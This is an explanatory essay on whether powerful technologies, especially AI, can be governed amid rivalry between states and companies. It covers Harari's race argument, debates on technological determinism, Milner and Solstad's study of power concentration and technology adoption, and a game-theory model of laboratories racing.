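# Can powerful technologies be governed when states and companies fail to coordinate?

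## What is the worry that technology is outrunning our ability to govern it?

Technology governance means the ways a society shapes how people develop and use a technology, including laws, treaties, norms, markets, legal liability and professional rules. Much of it is old and routine, such as building codes and driving tests. The worry that governance can no longer keep up with technology took its modern form with the atomic bomb, when some of the physicists closest to the subject began to warn governments about it. Since then, the argument has roughly been that a few technologies are powerful enough to harm everyone, and that states and companies still develop them quickly because each expects its rivals to do so.

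In the 2020s artificial intelligence (AI) became the main focus of this worry, and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, became the best-known person to voice it. Others reply that people have steered technologies before, that rivals cooperate more often than it seems, or that the warnings exaggerate the danger.

### Basic terms

Suppose the parents of thirty eleven-year-olds all want no smartphones in the class before age fourteen, but each family fears that its own child will be the one left out of the group chat. One family buys a phone, then five do, and by Christmas all thirty children have one. Every family likes this result less than the one they could have reached by acting together, which is what *coordination failure* means. Nobody has to be stupid or wicked for this to happen. One family can't fix it by refusing, because its child would lose the group chat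 and the other twenty-nine would keep their phones.

*Restraint* means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology that seems feasible. The parents could have agreed to delay giving their children phones, which would count as temporary restraint even if every child eventually got one. *Steering* means changing the order or form in which technologies arrive, without stopping them. The parents could have agreed to allow plain handsets first and social media later, with parental controls in place before the apps. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed steering for whole societies under the name differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

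Any such pact needs *verification*, a way for the parties to check that the others are keeping it. This is easy for parents, because an eleven-year-old cannot keep a new phone secret for long. A family *defects* if it breaks the pact while the others keep it. The pact can also fail through suspicion alone, because a family that suspects a defection may buy a phone as a precaution. *Governance* covers the pact and everything around it that the parents did not negotiate, including the school's own rules, the price of a handset, and the law on what an app may show a child.

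### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a society with no rivals would find it hard to regulate a technology at the right time. David Collingridge of the University of Aston described this problem in 1980. To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, a regulator can change it easily but has little idea what it will do. Once it has spread, its effects are clear, but it is hard to change because firms, laws and habits have grown up around it.

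Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a line the technology critic Evgeny Morozov chose for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). The smartphone is a reasonable example. In its first years, a government could have required a different design without upsetting many people, but it had no evidence of how phones affected teenagers. By the time parents and ministers were arguing over the evidence, banks, bus companies and schools had moved much of their business onto the phone.

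In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) responds to the dilemma by recommending less effort on predicting social effects and more on keeping a technology changeable after it has spread, rather than regulating early or giving up. This means preferring decisions that people can reverse or correct later, even if that requires some sacrifice now. Collingridge also used case studies to examine why mature technologies become so rigid, and concluded that the causes were entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale.

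Competition shortens the early period when a technology is easy to change. It also makes later changes harder, since a firm that stops to rebuild its product loses ground to firms that do not. The dilemma of timing and the failure to coordinate are separate problems, but each makes the other worse. Collingridge's remedy also assumes that the people who made a decision will still be able to undo it, and Harari devotes much of his argument to why, with AI, they might not be.

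### Harari's argument, step by step

Harari has made the case in talks, interviews and popular books, and the wording shifts from one to the next. The steps hold steady enough to number:

1. Human power grows faster than human wisdom.
2. AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself.
3. States and companies race to develop AI because they do not trust one another to hold back.
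4. Once a race is under way, attempts to regulate the most dangerous developments fail.
5. So, if the race continues, humans may lose control of AI and of much that depends on it.

The step about wisdom is the vaguest. Harari gave a version of it in July 2026, when an interviewer for the Spanish newspaper El País asked him how the most intelligent beings on Earth had come to wreck their own home. He answered, "We are unable to turn intelligence into wisdom and power into happiness" (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). He added that humans today are a thousand times more powerful than their Stone Age ancestors but not a thousand times happier. It is hard to say what evidence would count against this claim.

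Harari puts the thought more sharply in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks. In a passage quoted on the website Heroic, he writes that "power isn't wisdom" and lists the symptoms: an ecological system near collapse, inventions that might escape control, and governments that stockpile weapons when they ought to be uniting. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about the book for the retailer Barnes & Noble, he also writes that humanity has the wisdom to handle AI, provided that people cooperate. The two statements are consistent only if the missing wisdom is collective. The parents with their thirty phones knew what was good for their children. On this reading, the opening step is mostly a claim about coordination, which would be unsurprising from Harari. Introducing their conversation in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein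 remarks that Harari really has one major topic, cooperation.

The step about agency is more definite. Harari told Jiménez Barca that a knife cannot decide whether it is used for murder or for salad, and that nuclear energy does not choose between destroying a city and lighting one. An AI weapon on a drone could choose which building to hit, and might even invent another weapon. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk in Beijing, Harari (2025) says a coffee machine that makes espresso at the press of a button is not AI. It would count as AI if it studied its owner for weeks, predicted the order and made the cup unasked, and would undoubtedly count if it came up with a new drink the next day. The usual real example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that human players had not found in thousands of years.

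If Harari is right about this, governments must consider what an agent will do when nobody is directing it, as well as how people will use it. Most existing rules for dangerous tools target the user, through licences, penalties and deterrence.

### From Davos to Beijing

In January 2020, Harari told the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos that nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption were three threats to humanity. According to Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, almost every country will say that it doesn't want to build killer robots or genetically engineer babies, "but we can't trust our rivals not to do it," and so it must do it first. Harari concluded that it hardly matters who wins such a race, because humanity will lose.

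Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race* reports Harari's warning at the same meeting that once countries start to race, "the arms race logic takes over", and any hope of regulating the worst developments is gone. Unlike the speech, the report explains how this might happen. In its example, some countries let employers use an AI that analyses an applicant's entire life, while others ban it as dangerous and discriminatory. The adopters gain an economic edge, so companies in the cautious countries press their governments to allow it too. The surveillance could therefore spread even if no one wanted it for its own sake. Harari added that everybody agrees about the downside of launching nuclear weapons first, but countries and companies will believe that they benefit from going first with AI.

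This argument is plausible but incomplete. It explains why pressure on regulators builds up, but it does not show that they always yield, and many countries keep labour and safety laws that cost their exporters money. Harari also qualified his claim, telling Axios that an arms race "almost guarantees" the worst outcomes for privacy.

Harari's fears in 2020 were also different in kind from his later ones. The speech set aside the "science fiction scenario of robots rebelling against humans" and focused on what "far more primitive AI" could do. It could leave millions of workers with no economic value, turn poor countries into "data colonies" of rich ones and, above all, serve dictators. Harari expressed this last danger as an equation, B × C × D = AHH. Biological knowledge times computing power times data gives the ability to "hack" humans, which means knowing people well enough to predict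 and manipulate what they feel and choose. In all of these cases, a person or a government is still in charge. Harari's reasoning about rivals doesn't depend on the technology being an agent either, since it covered genetically engineered babies as well as robots. A reader who rejects his view of AI as an agent can still accept his account of the race, and need only reject the ending in which machines run things.

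By the time of *Nexus*, that ending had become central. Harari writes in the Barnes & Noble essay that the main risk is that people will lose control of the technology. Nuclear weapons presented one threat that anyone could picture, whereas AI presents hundreds, many of them hard to picture, such as new types of financial crisis or religious cults led by AI. Learner drivers are taught to brake before they accelerate, and Harari complains that people are doing the reverse with AI. His point is close to Collingridge's, though Collingridge would have added that nobody can know early on which controls a technology will need.

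In a March 2025 talk in Beijing, Harari said he had asked the leaders of AI development why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them answered that they would rather go carefully, but that if they slowed down and their competitors did not, the most ruthless people would dominate the world. He also asked whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they were building, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The same people assured him that they could. Harari called this the "paradox of trust" because the developers trust AI but not their human competitors, even though humans have thousands of years of experience with other humans and their craving for power, and almost none with AI.

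The testimony is informal, but it matters because the racers themselves give distrust as their reason for racing. It is less clear whether their two answers really conflict, since a developer can test, retrain or switch off a model but not a competitor. But Harari argues that a machine able to learn and change by itself may not stay the way its designers made it. The answer therefore depends on evidence about how well people can test and correct such systems.

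In Beijing, Harari proposed that humans build trust with one another before they build superintelligence. This plan is thin. He compared AI to a fleet of intelligent aliens due to land by 2030, and great powers do not usually come to trust one another that quickly. People may also need less trust than he suggests. The parents in the class do not have to trust one another if they can see who has a phone, and arms control between enemies relies on the same idea. Verification can partly replace trust, at least where the thing to check is visible.

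### Does Harari think the outcome is inevitable?

Headlines often suggest that technology is outrunning our ability to govern it. In August 2026 Harari gave a long interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, and the Russian site ИноСМИ translated part of it under a headline meaning "AI will defeat us". In that translation, *ИИ нас победит* (2026), Harari first says that AI will gain the upper hand within ten years if people keep accelerating it as they are doing, but that this is not inevitable, because humans are still in control in 2026. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), from Chile, reports Harari saying that the world might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. In ИноСМИ's summary, this became the possible loss of human control by 2028, a much stronger claim.

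Harari spent much of the interview attacking talk of inevitability. Elon Musk had recently told Beddoes that AI would far surpass human intelligence and bring enormous abundance, and that humans would probably not keep control of it. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reports that Harari thought the predictions about intelligence and control were quite likely on present trends. But he objected that the heads of AI companies excuse themselves from responsibility for the outcome when they call it inevitable. He also found Musk inconsistent for expecting AI to take over the world in ten years while worrying about a civil war in Britain in twenty.

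Harari does not quite resolve a difficulty in this argument. If distrust drives the race, a single company that stops will mostly hand the lead to somebody else, and the executive who asks "what can I do?" has half a point. The premise is therefore both grounds for blaming the racers and an excuse for them. Harari can hold them responsible only if they have options besides racing and stopping alone, such as pressing for rules that would also bind their competitors. The demands that cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026) lists from the interview are aimed more at governments: refuse AI systems legal personhood, forbid them to pass as human, and make candidates for office explain whether they would slow the race.

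In the interview, Harari also described how humans could lose control of finance. Few people understand bond markets even now. As AI devises financial instruments more complex than bonds, he expects people to hand it more of the decisions, until a crash comes that no adviser can explain to a president. Humans would then be like cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares they cannot understand. Harari had made nearly the same forecast at Davos in 2020, when he said the number of humans able to understand the financial system would reach zero "in a couple of decades". On this point his tone has changed more than his timetable, since a couple of decades from 2020 is about 2040 and ten years from 2026 is 2036.

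On 5 October 2026, Harari appeared in London with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel peace prize. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), the host, Carole Cadwalladr, summed up both speakers' message as "nothing is inevitable". This is a fair summary of Harari's view. He told Axios in 2020 that "nothing is really inevitable", citing the peaceful end of the Cold War. In the Davos speech, he said "Technology is never deterministic", because the same industrial machinery had served fascist, communist and liberal societies.

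Ressa asked whether AI development should stop or pause. Harari replied that this was "obviously not what we advocate", since AI can do much good in medicine, transport and schools. He argued that people should use existing AI for such purposes and not race to superintelligence, because nobody knows of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. He has in mind a gap more like that between humans and chickens than that between ministers and the cleverer physicists they direct. In the terms above, he favours restraint at the frontier and free use behind it. A laboratory whose business is building more capable models may see little difference between this and a pause. How much it differs depends on where someone draws the line between existing AI and the road to superintelligence.

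In London, Harari called the race to superintelligence "ideological, almost religious", whereas the explanation given at Davos and in Beijing had been distrust. The two explanations call for different remedies, because being able to trust its rivals would slow a company that races out of fear but not one that races out of conviction.

### Joy and Suleyman

Technologists had started this argument before Harari joined it. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups the means of mass destruction, and he proposed relinquishment, or giving up certain lines of research altogether. This is the strongest form of restraint, and it goes well beyond anything Harari asks for. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to Joy, warns against dismissing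 such doubters as Luddites, since early doubters of nuclear technology included Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt to be watchful in 1939, and Robert Oppenheimer after the war.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division, made a similar argument in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He argues that national rivalry and profit make it look impossible to contain AI and synthetic biology, but that societies must do so anyway. By containment he means the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. Suleyman is himself competing to develop AI, which gives his diagnosis some authority but also raises the question that Harari put to Musk. In November 2026 the two men discussed the future of AI in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance*.

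### Three claims that need separate tests

Popular versions of the worry tend to run three claims together. One is that technology has its own momentum, so that it develops largely by its own logic whatever people want. Technological determinism is the usual name for this family of views. Harari disowns it, and so do most specialists. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, scholars mostly hold that societies shape their technologies, while nearly every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as in some basic way out of control. (There is a subtler theory of momentum, on which people make a technology and then find it hard to turn.)

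The claim that rivals cannot coordinate is about people, and it could be true even if technology had no momentum. Harari's version, that rivals will not coordinate unless they come to trust one another more, already needs some qualification. In June 2026, InternetUA reports, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined AI chiefs from Microsoft and Meta in asking the US Congress for tighter control of orders for synthetic DNA, to keep AI from helping anyone make a dangerous pathogen. Competitors will evidently sign the same letter, but the burden of this one would fall largely on the companies that sell DNA, so it is weak evidence of whether the signatories would accept limits on their own models.

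The remaining claim is that the result is grave danger. But failing to coordinate is not always dangerous. Electronics makers sold incompatible chargers for years and did little harm. Danger also doesn't require a race, because one careless laboratory with no competitors could cause a disaster. "Grave danger" also covers everything from the digital dictatorships in the Davos speech to machines ruling over humans, and each of these needs its own evidence.

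The right response depends on the answers. If technology advanced regardless of what people decided, treaties would be wasted effort and adaptation the only sensible course. If the obstacle is distrust, then inspection, incentives and shared rules could help. If the warnings overstate the danger, restraint could do more harm than it prevents by delaying or blocking new medicines.

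## Does technology develop by its own momentum?

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco company that wants to automate all work, published about as strong a version of technological determinism as anyone has recently defended. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

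Most determinists claim less than this. Some say only that a large system is hard to change once it is built. Others say that competition narrows the choices, because a society that rejects a useful technology will eventually face one that adopted it. If the strong claim is right, a parliament can decide only whether its country adopts a technology early or late. If competition narrows the choices, how much a parliament can decide depends on how strong the competition is at the time.

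Nick Bostrom's version is the technological completion conjecture, set out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He suggests that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture leaves open when this will happen and by what route. A capability is broader than a technology. For example, aeroplanes and airships are different technologies that provide the same capability, crossing an ocean by air. Bostrom's reason is that even a neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and general knowledge improve, until a tiny effort is enough.

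He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach after any amount of work, or people might be able to reach one but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. The conjecture could still be true if the Industrial Revolution had come at another time or never, and it does not imply that anyone will use a capability once it exists. It therefore has no bearing on most of what governments do. It is also very hard to test because it has no deadline, and a capability still missing in 2026 may be developed in 2500.

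### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the classic account of technology as a force with its own logic in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used *la technique* to mean every method that people have rationally worked out for the greatest efficiency in any field, including office management and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul thought that once people compare methods by efficiency alone, they have nothing left to decide, just as nobody deliberates over whether three or four is larger. He also thought that technique grows without anyone directing it, because thousands of people make small improvements and each improvement creates problems that call for more technique.

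Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, took up the theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He focused less on efficiency than on how people lose track of what they are doing. They drift as they introduce one technology after another, each with unintended effects. They also adjust their aims to suit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a school that has bought tablets for every pupil may come to value the kind of learning that a tablet can test.

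People often cite Ellul and Winner together, but the drift Winner describes has no fixed destination. If he is right, the future is out of control, which is a problem for governments, but no one can claim to know which technologies must come next.

From the 1980s, a generation of sociologists and historians known as social constructivists rejected the idea that technology develops by its own momentum. They studied how particular technologies came about and found people with competing ideas, many dead ends, and no independent force directing the process. Early bicycle makers, for example, did not know what the bicycle would end up looking like. Social constructivists used "determinist" mainly as an insult. The political scientist Allan Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, in one of their leading departments. He wanted to explain large patterns in history, and has said that his teachers told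 him the question was a mistake.

### Dafoe's theory of competition

Dafoe answered them in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and explained its ideas more informally in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. By then he was running frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the AI race.

Dafoe sorts the claims that go under the name of technological determinism. One of them, technological politics, is that people build their political aims into things. The planners of Paris, for example, laid out straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Another is technological momentum, the historian Thomas Hughes's idea that a system becomes hard to redirect after people have invested money and skill in it. American cities that spread out around the car are a standard case. Collingridge had a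 similar worry that technologies become harder to change as they age. Dafoe also lists Winner's idea of a sea of unintended consequences. None of these claims requires history to have only one possible course.

Dafoe also observes that scholars' conclusions tend to follow the scale at which they work. Those who study a single laboratory or design dispute usually conclude that people and ideas decided the outcome. Those who study centuries usually find patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe compares them to scientists studying waves. One group sees that wind ripples the water, and another sees that thrown rocks do. A third person reports that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The others could fairly complain that nobody has yet explained how the moon could pull on water, but they would be wrong to dismiss the report for that reason.

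Dafoe's proposed mechanism for technology is *military-economic adaptationism*. A new technology at first only opens a door, which any group may ignore, but in Dafoe's words, "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group uses the technology to gain wealth or military power, the others must in time adopt it or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds of this, the ways of life that remain are mostly those that adopted what was useful, even if nobody intended that result.

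Conquest is rare, so much of the pressure on governments must come from anticipating it. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers discard a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane. Governments likewise imagine what a rival might do to them and reform before it happens.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe overstates the result when he says the country forgot the technology, since Japanese farmers kept many matchlocks for hunting and for scaring animals away from their crops. But Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships, threatened to bombard the shore, and demanded trade. He said he would return with more ships. Within fifteen years a new regime had taken power and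 begun to import Western industry as fast as it could. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, added that Japan could refuse the technology for so long only because it was surrounded by sea, and that a country on the Asian steppes would not have had that choice.

China fits the theory less well. It faced the same Western powers and had already lost a war to Britain by 1842, yet comparable economic change came about three decades after Japan's. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan modernised its state while China failed to, starting from the premise that states differ in their ability to modernise, however real the threat. China lost wars and territory because it was slow to modernise, but it survived. The two governments responded quite differently to similar pressure, and the gap of a generation between them, though short in Dafoe's kind of history, is very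 long in politics.

The part about anticipation is the hardest to test. Wiblin asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really adopts technologies for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thought appeals to national security still influence domestic politics. He also granted that if leaders act on a threat they have only imagined, an observer could just as easily attribute their actions to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. Harari's shift from blaming distrust to blaming a near-religious ideology has the same problem, because an executive who fears rivals may do exactly the same things as one who believes in a mission.

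### Measuring the pressure

If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when competition between states is fiercer. Helen Milner of Princeton University and Sondre Solstad of The Economist tested a close version of this prediction in *Technological Change and the International System*. They point out that most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad, so they differ in how fast they adopt it. Adoption usually hurts somebody, and the losers lobby their government to block it. A government that gives in risks being weak in a future dispute with another state.

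In Milner and Solstad's model, when two states quarrel, the weaker one backs down if they differ greatly in strength, but both escalate if they are close. When power is spread evenly across the world, a government is more likely to face a rival near its own strength, so falling slightly behind is more dangerous. Milner and Solstad therefore expected governments to adopt new technology faster whenever power became less concentrated.

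To measure concentration they used an established index. It gives each state a share, *s*, of the world's power, averaged over total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. With *n* states, the score is

√[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

which equals 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if a single state has everything. In practice it stayed between 0.22 and 0.42. They set this against the yearly growth, per head of population, in the use of twenty technologies such as railways, telephones and tractors. The data cover 1820 to 2008 and include about 82,500 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year.

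When the concentration of power among states fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in technology use rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, which is about 31% faster. War, civil war and changes of regime all had smaller effects. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against an enemy, the relationship was about a fifth stronger. One would expect this if states adopt technology because they fear other states.

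The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so the study has fewer than two hundred values for the main cause it tests, and those from neighbouring years are similar. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on 188 yearly world averages, where concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in pace. In the country-by-country version, all their predictors together accounted for about 9%. The difference illustrates Dafoe's point about scale. Averaging over the whole world cancels out national peculiarities and leaves the pressure countries share, while someone watching a single ministry would see mostly peculiarities.

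Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the index includes steel and energy, which are partly technology themselves. The result held when Milner and Solstad removed them. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, while changes in adoption did not help to predict later changes in concentration. This is stronger evidence about the order of events than about their cause.

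The case study is Swedish railways. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament turned down proposals to fund them, and private attempts in the 1840s failed. Large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the state decided to build railways, and Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on them. Everybody in the debate had already known that railways could move troops, but politicians had become more worried that they would need to move them.

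The Swedish case supports Dafoe but counts against the strong claim. Competition eventually pushed Sweden to adopt the technology, but the legislature had kept it out for a quarter of a century, even though it more than halved the cost of freight.

Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for the twenty technologies, so their results concern only the spread of existing technologies. They also doubt that the theory applies as well to missile guidance or to the most advanced technology, such as the machines that make chipmaking equipment. Leading states may try to keep these technologies from others, which is easier when there are few leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Restraint may therefore be easier with two dominant powers than with seven.

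### Simultaneous invention

The founders of Mechanize argue for a stronger claim than Dafoe does. They say their choice between building AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them is a false one, because somebody will build the replacement regardless. Their essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The fullest criticism of it is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, whose title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance who is saved. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs to make AI that helps people stay employed.

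Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, without knowing of each other, discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

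These cases show that when the parts and knowledge are in place, an invention rarely depends on one person. If Bell had been ill that February, people would still have had the telephone from Gray. An inventor or company that alone refuses to work on a technology will therefore probably not delay it for long.

Simultaneous inventions are much weaker evidence about how the necessary parts and knowledge came to exist. Hall and Héroult both depended on dynamos that could supply a lot of cheap electricity, and other people had paid to develop those dynamos. They had read much the same chemistry and hoped to sell to much the same market. Two inventors like these share most of the history that led to their invention, so their work doesn't show separate histories arriving at the same result.

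The jet engine also shows how long a workable idea can go without money. Whittle filed his patent in 1930, but the Air Ministry was not interested, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the renewal fee. Private backers and then the approach of war rescued the project. Although the first working engines appeared at about the same time, this was seven years after Whittle's patent, and a government could have had a jet engine during those years if it had wanted one.

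Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out things that could have been invented but weren't. Drago points to the geared device that Greeks in the second century BC used to calculate the movements of the heavens. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. That gap of some 1,500 years is hard to explain if inventions appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist.

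Barnett and colleagues also estimate, from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe makes a better version of this argument. The basic ideas behind neural networks existed decades before computing was cheap enough to use them. If nobody had thought of them by then, computing would soon have become so cheap that any doctoral student could have stumbled on them, so the breakthrough could hardly have come much earlier or later than it did.

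This is persuasive if one takes the falling price of computing as given. But people funded the work that lowered the price, and some of them were not seeking profit. Drago notes that the Apollo programme gave the integrated circuit a stable early market, when nobody would have gone to the moon for profit. He adds that Google chose to publish the design that modern language models use, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors. He thinks such decisions brought general AI closer by decades, but that is a guess. A safer claim is that they changed the date by some years, which may be as much time as a regulator needs.

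### Isolated civilisations

The second argument in the Mechanize essay is that societies with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, gridded cities, dyed cotton, currency, the number zero, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, comparing this to the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved separately but have much the same camera-like structure.

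Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which is on their list of things that separate civilisations developed. Mesoamericans knew about wheels and put them on small toy-like figures, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have roads, including raised Maya causeways paved with lime cement, one of which was more than sixty miles long and nearly straight. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them instead of harnessing them to carts.

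His llama example is the weaker half of this argument because llamas lived thousands of kilometres from Mexico, in the Andes, where roads often climbed by steps. A determinist can also say that wheels weren't useful enough in that terrain to be worth the trouble. That may be true, but it makes the theory depend on local conditions, so no one can use it to predict what a society will build.

The comparison counts even more strongly against the claim that technologies arrive in the same order. Mesoamericans used zero and built large cities without iron tools or carts. Europeans had iron and carts for two thousand years before they adopted zero. A list of what the two civilisations had in common in 1519 doesn't show the order in which each acquired its technologies, and it omits the steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships that only the Spanish had.

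Drago anticipates the reply that Mexico City is full of wheels today. The Spanish brought them, which Dafoe would explain as a result of contact and conquest, and we can infer little from it about what the Aztecs would have invented if left alone.

### Technologies with no substitute

The essay's argument about restraint is the hardest to answer. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite efforts to limit them. They also cite the Catholic monarchies' failure to control the printing press, Britain's failed ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five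 years. They treat human cloning as a real exception, but say it proves little so far because an advantage from cloning would take decades or centuries to appear.

In each failure of control cited to show that technology develops by its own momentum, one state or a few were trying to keep to themselves something that already existed and that others badly wanted. These failures are good evidence that secrets leak, but weaker evidence about what happens when the states most able to build a technology agree not to. Even nuclear weapons are a mixed case for the momentum view, since only nine states have any and several times that number could have built them.

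Drago's counterexample is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute either. Governments and investors then funded solar and wind power while these were still too expensive to compete, and large-scale production brought the cost down. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled, so early buyers lowered the price for later ones. People therefore partly decide whether a technology has a cheap substitute. Dafoe is more doubtful, and suspects that most accounts of alternatives not pursued overstate how good they were. Solar power does not really settle the disagreement, since it succeeded because it became cheap, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but early funding made that happen sooner.

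Drago's most general objection is that nothing could count against the thesis. Its defenders can say that any technology a society adopts must have offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology it declines must not have. This objection is largely fair to the way the essay uses the thesis, as its treatment of cloning shows. Defenders could make the thesis testable by saying in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a society could hold out against them. For example, events could refute the claim that any nation that declines advanced AI will be visibly poorer or weaker within fifteen years.

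He also thinks the hiring notice shows that Barnett and colleagues don't believe full automation is inevitable, since they wouldn't need to recruit for it if it were. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can work toward an outcome they consider inevitable. Marx wrote a pamphlet to bring about a revolution that he considered a law of history, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he believed was sealed. Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can hasten or delay full automation, and they want to hasten it because they expect it to bring cures and great wealth. But trying to hasten it makes sense only if people can choose to change the timing, and the timing is much of what those who want to slow AI down are asking for.

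The essay ends with a much narrower claim than its image of the stream and the valley suggests. It says that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when the technology gives its adopters a "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantage, though delay and regulation may still be possible. Such an advantage is always over a rival, so each side has it only if the other goes without the technology. Each side fears going without only if it expects the other to adopt it.

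## Why do rivals race when each would prefer that all slow down?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two main explanations for a race that nobody wants. One is that each side gains by racing even when it is sure the other will hold back. The other is that each side would prefer to hold back if its rival did too, but is not sure enough that it will. More trust could end the second kind of race but not the first, because a rival that holds back out of trust is easier to beat.

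The people in the AI race talk as if they keep racing because they fear their rivals won't slow down. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down." Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want the same thing.

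### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two AI laboratories, Ash and Birch, must each choose between racing and restraint. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each laboratory, counting everything it cares about. Ash's payoff comes first.

| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Ash restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ash races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ash does better by racing, whatever Birch does. If Birch holds back, Ash gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Birch races, Ash gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists therefore say that racing *dominates*. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects whom the police question separately, and who each do better to confess whatever the other does.

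If Ash and Birch play only once, talking won't help, since each would do better to break a promise to hold back. Trust makes things slightly worse, because racing gains Ash two points if Birch holds back but only one if Birch races. Harari's plan to build trust first would fail between players with these payoffs.

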